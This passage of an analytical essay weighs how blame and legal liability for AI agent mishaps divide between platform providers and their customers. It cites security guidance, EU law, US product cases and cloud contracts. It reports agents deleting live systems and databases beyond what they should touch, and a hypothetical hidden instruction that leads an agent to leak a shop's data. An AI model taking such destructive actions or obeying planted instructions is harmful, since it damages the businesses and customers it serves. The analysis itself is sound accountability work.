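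Amazon's description of the default is also too broad, at least for the version of Kiro that AWS documented in August 2026. Kiro's *Autopilot* describes the starting mode, in which the agent changes files without asking at each step. Shell commands, however, need approval unless the user has listed them as trusted. Deleting an environment would normally take a command, so Amazon's statement may well be accurate for the deletion, if Kiro worked the same way in December.

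A user can weaken that protection without realising it. Kiro's desktop version checks only how a command begins, so if a developer trusts everything that starts with the name of a harmless program, a destructive command attached to the end will also run. AWS tells users that they have "full responsibility" for writing the patterns carefully, but AWS chose the matching method. For the command-line version, AWS describes a better method, which creates a separate rule for each command in a chain. AWS could therefore have made the desktop version safer, and it shares the blame with the user for a bad match.

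Amazon was also on both sides of the shared responsibility model, because it makes Kiro and employs the people who were using it. "User error" here means an error by Amazon's own staff, working with a role that Amazon gave them. According to Engadget, the company had set a target of 80% weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption. An employer that pushes a tool this hard is responsible for checking what the tool can access.

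Afterwards, Amazon changed its own default and now requires a second person to review access to production systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, also drawing on the Financial Times, reports that AI tools previously had the same permissions as human operators, with no mandatory review. Amazon announced no change to Kiro itself, so a customer who connects Kiro to a live system has to arrange a similar review, which is difficult for a shop with one developer.

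Amazon described this kind of failure better a few months later, after problems with its shopping website. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied AI was the cause and said its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. Amazon thereby acknowledged both the error and the missing limit that made it more damaging.

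### Changing one fact at a time

These incidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences affect the blame. In imaginary cases, we can change one detail and keep the rest the same. Suppose again that the lamp shop's sandbox has open network access by default, but this time the hidden instruction makes the agent send out the shop's wholesale price list, which harms only the shop.

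The developer deserves much more of the blame for this leak if they knew about the danger and had an easy way to remove it. That would be true if the setup page warned that the agent can send data to any website and had a button to close the network, but the developer clicked past it. It would not be true if the provider mentioned the open network only in a reference table that the developer never read, even though the leak would have the same causes.

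A provider that warned customers about a permissive default deserves less blame, but still deserves some, because the warning shows that it knew of the danger. AWS told customers not to use its AgentCore toolkit's roles in production, so it can't claim it didn't know they were too broad. A provider that knows about a danger and has a safer setting available needs a good reason not to make that setting the default. It might have one if, for instance, nearly all its tenants need open network access.

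PocketOS is more to blame for depending on Railway's backups than for misjudging its token. Railway had stated in its documentation that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, and someone planning disaster recovery could be expected to look there. But according to Crane, the page where PocketOS created the token had no warning that the token could delete a database.

Two shops that never received a warning could lose the same price list through open network access. The first shop had open access by default. The second started with a closed network, but its developer opened it to the whole internet so that the agent could track parcels. The two configurations are identical on the day of the leak, but in the second case the provider had supplied a safeguard and the developer had removed it.

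Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose case Nolan also describes, was in a similar position to the second developer. He was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to delete the live system and years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote, with good reason, that he had relied on the agent too much and that letting it carry out changes from start to finish had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

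A provider can still share the blame when a customer removes a safeguard. If the lamp shop's platform offered only a closed network or a completely open one, the developer had to accept the risk of opening the agent to the whole internet so that it could reach one courier. The provider could also share the blame if the safeguard was an approval prompt that appeared 200 times a day and the platform's own records showed most customers turning it off, because the provider would have known that the prompt wasn't protecting those customers.

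This is also why the Amazon engineer's actions matter. Amazon can reasonably blame user error, as far as Kiro is concerned, if the engineer deliberately told Kiro to trust a dangerous command. But if the engineer merely used the role and settings Amazon provided, the error was in that role and those settings.

Suppose two shops each read a clear warning and decide to keep the open network. One loses its wholesale prices, and the other loses its shoppers' names and addresses. The first shop has little to complain about, because it knowingly risked its own information. The second is more to blame, because it took the same risk with other people's information.

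The provider's position changes too. It can reasonably point to its warning when a shop loses its own price list, but that doesn't answer a complaint from a shopper, who never saw the warning.

Crane had a complaint against Railway, but his own customers had been harmed too. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS can tell Railway that nobody warned it about the token, but the rental firms had never heard of the token, and PocketOS had left it where an agent could find it. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, so he evidently accepted that PocketOS had to help repair the damage, whoever was to blame.

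Whether a provider is answerable to people it knows nothing about depends on what it sells. If it advertises agents for support desks, it knows that tickets contain names and addresses, even if it has never heard of the particular shop using them. A provider that rents out sandboxes for testing code has a better excuse for not expecting personal data if a customer fills one with shoppers' complaints.

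## What law and official guidance require

A provider can deserve blame for a default without breaking any law. Governments have published plenty of advice on limiting what agents can do, but companies don't have to follow it. Few binding rules mention default settings, and the main European one doesn't cover most hosted agents.

### Advice from security agencies

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Under the heading "Secure by default", they recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, that error handling limit the effects of a failure, and that agents keep working in part when some functions fail.

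These recommendations cover what an agent does when something goes wrong, not what access it starts with, so they don't help a provider decide whether a sandbox's network should be open or closed by default. An agent that always stops when uncertain might still send the lamp shop's tickets to a stranger, because a hidden instruction can mislead it without making it uncertain.

The agencies address this advice to "vendors and operators". By operators they seem to mean organisations that run agents, such as the lamp shop, rather than platform operators. Both the provider and the shop should therefore set safe configurations, but the agencies don't say who is responsible for a setting that neither of them touched. They also want "system designers or operators", rather than the agent, to decide when an action needs a person's approval, but they don't say whether the provider or the tenant should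 make that decision.

Other parts of the guidance come closer to addressing default permissions. The agencies advise companies that build and sell agents to include fail-safe defaults, containment that limits how far damage can spread, and logging that is on from the start. They also recommend an approved list of tools and versions, which would catch a ticket server that gains a bulk-delete function after the developer has reviewed it. Where mistakes could do serious harm, they want a person to approve actions such as deleting critical records or sending data out over the network. A sandbox that holds private data and can contact any website without approval doesn't meet that standard.

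Three of the agencies' five example scenarios involve excessive access, and in each the customer granted it. In one, which resembles the lamp shop's situation, an agent that sorts support tickets receives broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component made by another company and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. None of the scenarios involves an organisation that simply kept the access a setup script had created.

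The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A support desk that holds home addresses would struggle to meet that condition, whatever its agent's default permissions. The guidance has no legal force. The agencies state that it isn't legal advice and that they accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

NIST has so far been less specific. Its report AI 800-5, by Riggs and colleagues, summarises the comments filed in March 2026 and places no duty on providers. Commenters widely agreed that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, and they suggested that the government offer implementation guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

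*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a standard from the European standards body ETSI, and a standard normally binds a company only if a contract or a law requires compliance. It is worded more like law, though, because most of its provisions state what companies "shall" do. It has no provision on default settings. The closest is a requirement that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that somebody assess the risk of those permissions.

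ETSI assigns that requirement jointly to "Developers" and "System Operators". It defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts an AI system, and a system operator as anyone responsible for deploying one, including companies that do so for others under contract. An agent platform's provider fits both definitions, and the lamp shop probably does too. If a setup script gives the shop's agent too much access, the provider and the shop can each argue that the other should have restricted it.

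ETSI's rules on sharing information are more useful to a tenant. An outside developer must give the deploying organisation the information it needs to guide its users on configuration, and must tell it about threats the developer can't resolve. Companies must also reassess the risks whenever they add or update a setting. A provider that followed the standard could still choose an open network, but it would have to assess the risks first and warn tenants about any it couldn't fix.

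Advice can gain some legal weight over time, as Wallsten and Oh Lam warned about voluntary frameworks. In a negligence case, a court may consider what experts recommended at the time of the harm. If the lamp shop sued its provider over an open network, it could cite the joint guidance as evidence that the danger was well known by May 2026. The provider could also cite it in its defence, because the agencies told organisations like the shop to limit their agents' privileges.

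### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) legally requires manufacturers to supply products with digital elements in "a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. The category covers most connected devices and installed software. Manufacturers must also prevent unauthorised access, limit the ways an attacker could get in, process only necessary data and record relevant activity.

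The Act doesn't list the settings that make a configuration secure. Manufacturers have to work them out from a risk assessment. In July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on how to do this. According to law firm Orrick's summary of the guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers can't judge risks by their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. They have to reach an appropriate level of security, and may have to change the product's design or purpose if the available safeguards can't achieve it.

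ETSI, by contrast, lets system operators consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. A provider using the cost model described earlier might find that an open network is the cheaper default overall because so many tenants need one. Under the Act, that finding alone wouldn't justify the open default if it left a serious security risk unaddressed.

Manufacturers can depart from the secure default only for a tailor-made product, one fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business user, and only if both sides explicitly agree to different terms. A bank that commissioned an agent for its own fraud team might qualify. The lamp shop wouldn't qualify by accepting a standard agreement at signup, because it would get the same product as everyone else.

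The exception applies to what the manufacturer supplies, so an ordinary customer can still loosen a setting afterwards. The Act also requires instructions explaining how changes to the product can affect data security. Those instructions would serve much the same purpose as the loosening guide that CISA recommends.

The Act entered into force in December 2024, but the duty to supply a secure default applies only from 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. A software update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risk, so an update that made a restrictive default permissive might trigger some of the Act's duties for an older product. According to Orrick, though, the manufacturer wouldn't have to bring the entire product into compliance.

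Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting older products. They must give a first warning of an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

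The EU's legal database marks the Cyber Resilience Act as changed since its adoption, but the current consolidated version still has the original publication date, 20 November 2024. The timetable has not changed, and in July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* repeated the 2027 date for the main duties.

### When a hosted agent is a product

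Most hosted agents appear to fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the European Commission's guidance that software which "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" isn't a covered product on that basis alone. The guidance shows how the Commission interprets the Act, but it isn't binding, and a court could disagree. If a customer reaches its agent only through an API, the provider probably has no duty under the Act to block the sandbox's network access by default.

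The answer may change if the provider also supplies software that the shop installs. The Act covers a product together with its "remote data processing", meaning processing elsewhere that the manufacturer designed or commissioned and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A desktop app from the provider, for example, is a product. If the app can't run an agent without the provider's servers, the hosted harness behind it probably counts as remote data processing. The duty to supply a secure default could then extend to the agent's network and tools.

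A provider that gives the app away may still have the duty, because the Act treats free software as commercial if the manufacturer uses it to earn money from other services, such as paid agent sessions. Two shops could therefore rent the same agent with the same open network, exposing their shoppers to the same danger, but only the shop that had installed the app would have the Act's protection.

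A company can also build its own product on a rented agent, as when a software firm sells shops a stock-control app that uses another company's agent platform. The Act excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so it probably wouldn't cover the platform's defaults. The firm would still have to secure its own app, and could refuse to use a platform whose defaults made that difficult.

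NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security, applies to cloud services run by medium-sized and large companies. It requires these companies to manage risks to the systems they use to provide those services, but it has no equivalent rule about the configuration customers start with. A provider could therefore protect its own servers well and still give every new tenant an open sandbox.

The EU's AI Act is unlikely to fill this gap for the lamp shop. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and the shop's refund agent isn't obviously one of these. Lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission may later publish guidance on how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act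 interact.

Article 25 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers defaults, but places the duty mainly on the tenant. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must ensure that, by default, it processes only what each purpose requires. For shoppers' complaints, that organisation is the lamp shop. If the platform's starting settings let the agent read every ticket, the shop has to narrow them, even though the provider chose them. The regulation only encourages product makers to help.

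Lawmakers can specify a default much more precisely, by naming a feature and its starting value. Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission proposed a law on children's online safety under which AI companions would be off by default. That proposal is unlikely to become law before 2028, and no comparable EU rule specifies default network access or tool permissions for business agents.

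### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers much of the hosted software that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. People can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

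The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. It is unclear which of the two covers a hosted platform that launched before that date but changes every week. Courts may have to decide when a change is substantial enough to create a new product. The Directive takes effect through each member state's legislation, so a claimant has to rely on the national version.

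An unsafe default could be a defect. Courts will ask whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, taking into account its design, instructions, foreseeable uses and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A court could presume that an agent was defective if the Cyber Resilience Act applied to it, the provider had ignored the duty to supply a secure default, and that duty was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

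According to the Directive's introductory text, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is what the public is entitled to expect. A notice telling developers not to use a broad role in production might therefore be a weak defence if the role came with the product and the provider could easily have supplied a narrower one.

But the lamp shop probably couldn't use the Directive to recover its own losses. Only natural persons can claim, so the shop can't if it is a company. If one person owned the shop without forming a company, the owner could claim only for certain kinds of damage. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, loss of data used for such purposes, and purely financial losses, so it wouldn't cover a deleted ticket archive or fifty wrong refunds.

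Shoppers are natural persons, but the Directive may not help them much after a leak. It covers the destruction or corruption of personal data, and leaked data may still be intact. An invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself. A shopper could have a claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological injury, though that would be difficult to prove.

The GDPR is a better route for most of them. It allows compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach of its rules. Shoppers could claim from the lamp shop, which decides how to use their data. A provider that only processes the data for the shop would be liable only if it had broken its own duties under the regulation or gone against the shop's instructions. An open default that the shop never changed wouldn't automatically meet either condition.

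The Directive matters more when an agent can injure people or damage their private belongings. Suppose a photo-storage company rents an agent whose default role lets it delete any file, and the agent misreads a request and erases customers' family pictures. Those customers could claim from the storage company, and perhaps from the platform's provider as the maker of a defective component. A company found liable couldn't reduce their compensation on the grounds that someone else also contributed to the loss, or exclude their claims in a contract.

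### A school bus without an alarm

The closest case in American product law to an agent with an optional safeguard is probably *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), decided by New York's highest court. A driver sued the manufacturer after a reversing school bus hit her in her employer's yard. The manufacturer had offered an optional alarm that sounded when the bus reversed. The employer, a bus company, knew about the alarm but chose not to buy it, partly because the noise would disturb people living near the yard.

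The driver argued that the bus was defective because the alarm wasn't standard. The court rejected that argument and set out when a manufacturer may leave a safety feature optional. Three conditions have to hold:

- The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the feature is available.
- The product isn't unreasonably dangerous without the feature in some normal circumstances of use.
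- The buyer is able to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the feature in its own intended use.

When all three conditions hold, the buyer can judge the risk better than the manufacturer can. This reasoning resembles Calabresi and Hirschoff's test of who can best compare the cost of a precaution with the danger. If any condition fails, the usual rule applies and the manufacturer may be liable for the design.

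No court appears to have applied this doctrine to a hosted agent's permissions, so the following example is only an analogy. Suppose a platform offers an approval gate for refunds that is off by default, and asks each tenant during setup whether to turn it on. The lamp shop declines because its clerks are busy.

The provider asked the shop about the gate, so the shop knows it is available. It would be harder to show that the shop knows the product thoroughly. The bus company ran a fleet and employed people who reversed buses every day, whereas the lamp shop may have built its first agent last month. A bank whose engineers had tested the agent for weeks would be much more like the bus company. The buyer must actually know about the feature, so no tenant would meet the condition if the gate appeared only in a reference document that nobody there had opened.

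Whether the agent is unreasonably dangerous without the gate depends on its other limits. A refund agent might be reasonably safe without a clerk's approval if it has a $100 limit and a daily maximum and can pay only to the original card. An agent that could send any amount to any account would be hard to defend. A provider might point out that many tenants use agents only to search public documents, where a gate would add little. That would help satisfy this condition, which requires only that use without the gate be safe in some normal circumstances. But the shop's own use still matters when a court asks whether the shop could weigh the risks.

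The lamp shop can only partly judge those risks. It knows what a normal refund is and how much a day's mistakes would cost, but it probably doesn't know how often hidden instructions mislead the model it has chosen. It could therefore make an informed decision about a gate on small refunds more easily than about one on outgoing network requests. If the provider published its test results beside the setting, the shop could make a better-informed decision, and the provider could argue more convincingly that the decision was the shop's.

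In *Scarangella*, the injured driver's employer had declined the alarm, and that choice protected the manufacturer from her claim. Applied to agents, the doctrine could let a tenant's informed refusal defeat a shopper's claim against the provider, even though the shopper, like the driver, had no say in the decision. Anyone who thinks outsiders deserve extra protection would see this as a reason not to extend the doctrine to agents.

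New York's highest court later ruled in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York* (2019) that the doctrine could apply to products sold to rental companies. A man had died while using a rented loader that lacked an optional protective door, and the court ordered a new trial. Because the rental company had chosen the equipment, a court would consider what the company knew rather than what its customer knew. This gives some support to focusing on what a tenant knows rather than what its clerks and shoppers know.

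The legal question is different if the gate is on by default and the tenant removes it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the same court held that a manufacturer wasn't liable after a buyer cut a hole in a machine's safety gate. But New York law treats a guard differently if the manufacturer deliberately designed the product to work without it. A provider that lets developers remove an approval gate with one word in a configuration file has arguably designed its product that way. It might also have to warn developers about the danger of removing the gate. A restrictive default could improve a provider's legal position, but it wouldn't settle who is liable.

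This assumes that a hosted agent is a product, which American courts haven't settled. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app, at least where they concerned the app's design. New York also generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law, so a claim over wrong refunds would probably fail before a court reached the three conditions. The doctrine would matter more if an agent ordered the wrong medicine for a hospital and a patient was hurt.

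### What the contract leaves to the customer

For the lamp shop's own losses, its contract with the provider may matter more than any of these laws. Standard cloud contracts commonly shift risk to the customer. The provider supplies the service "as is", without promising that it will be suitable or free of errors, and the customer accepts responsibility for its configuration and its users. The provider also excludes liability for lost profits and lost data, and limits any other liability to a fixed sum, often the fees for the previous twelve months.

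Suppose the shop pays $300 a month for its agent and a leak costs it $20,000. If the contract limits liability to twelve months' fees, the shop could recover at most $3,600, even if it proved that the provider had broken the contract. If most of the loss came from customers who stopped buying lamps, the exclusion of lost profits might reduce the payment to almost nothing. The contract would then give the provider little financial reason to spend money on a safer default.

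The contract may also require the shop to indemnify the provider, which means paying the provider's costs if somebody else sues over the shop's use of the agent. If a shopper sued the provider after a leak, whether the shop had to pay would depend on the contract's wording. If the term covered "customer's configuration", it would be unclear whether that included settings that nobody at the shop chose. OpenAI's division of duties leaves the same doubt.

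Courts don't enforce every contract term that limits liability. In New York, a company generally can't use a contract to limit its liability for gross negligence, meaning conduct that shows reckless indifference to others. English law generally requires a business to show that the limits on liability in its standard terms are reasonable. These rules help customers in extreme cases, but a provider that documented a permissive default and offered a way to restrict it probably wasn't grossly negligent.

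A contract can't stop shoppers from bringing any claims the law gives them, or stop a regulator from fining a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. Where that Act applies, the provider can't use its standard terms to avoid the duty to supply a secure default, because the exception requires both a tailor-made product and an agreement.

Tenants could use contracts to get protection that the law doesn't give them. The Cyber Resilience Act explicitly allows buyers to demand more security than it requires. ETSI recommends that companies using cloud services check that their contracts support its security requirements, and that they agree in advance who will help after an incident. A bank could ask its provider to list every default on the day of signing, give 90 days' notice before loosening one, and pay for losses caused by a change it didn't announce. The lamp shop probably couldn't negotiate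 such terms, so it would get them only if the provider put them in its standard agreement.
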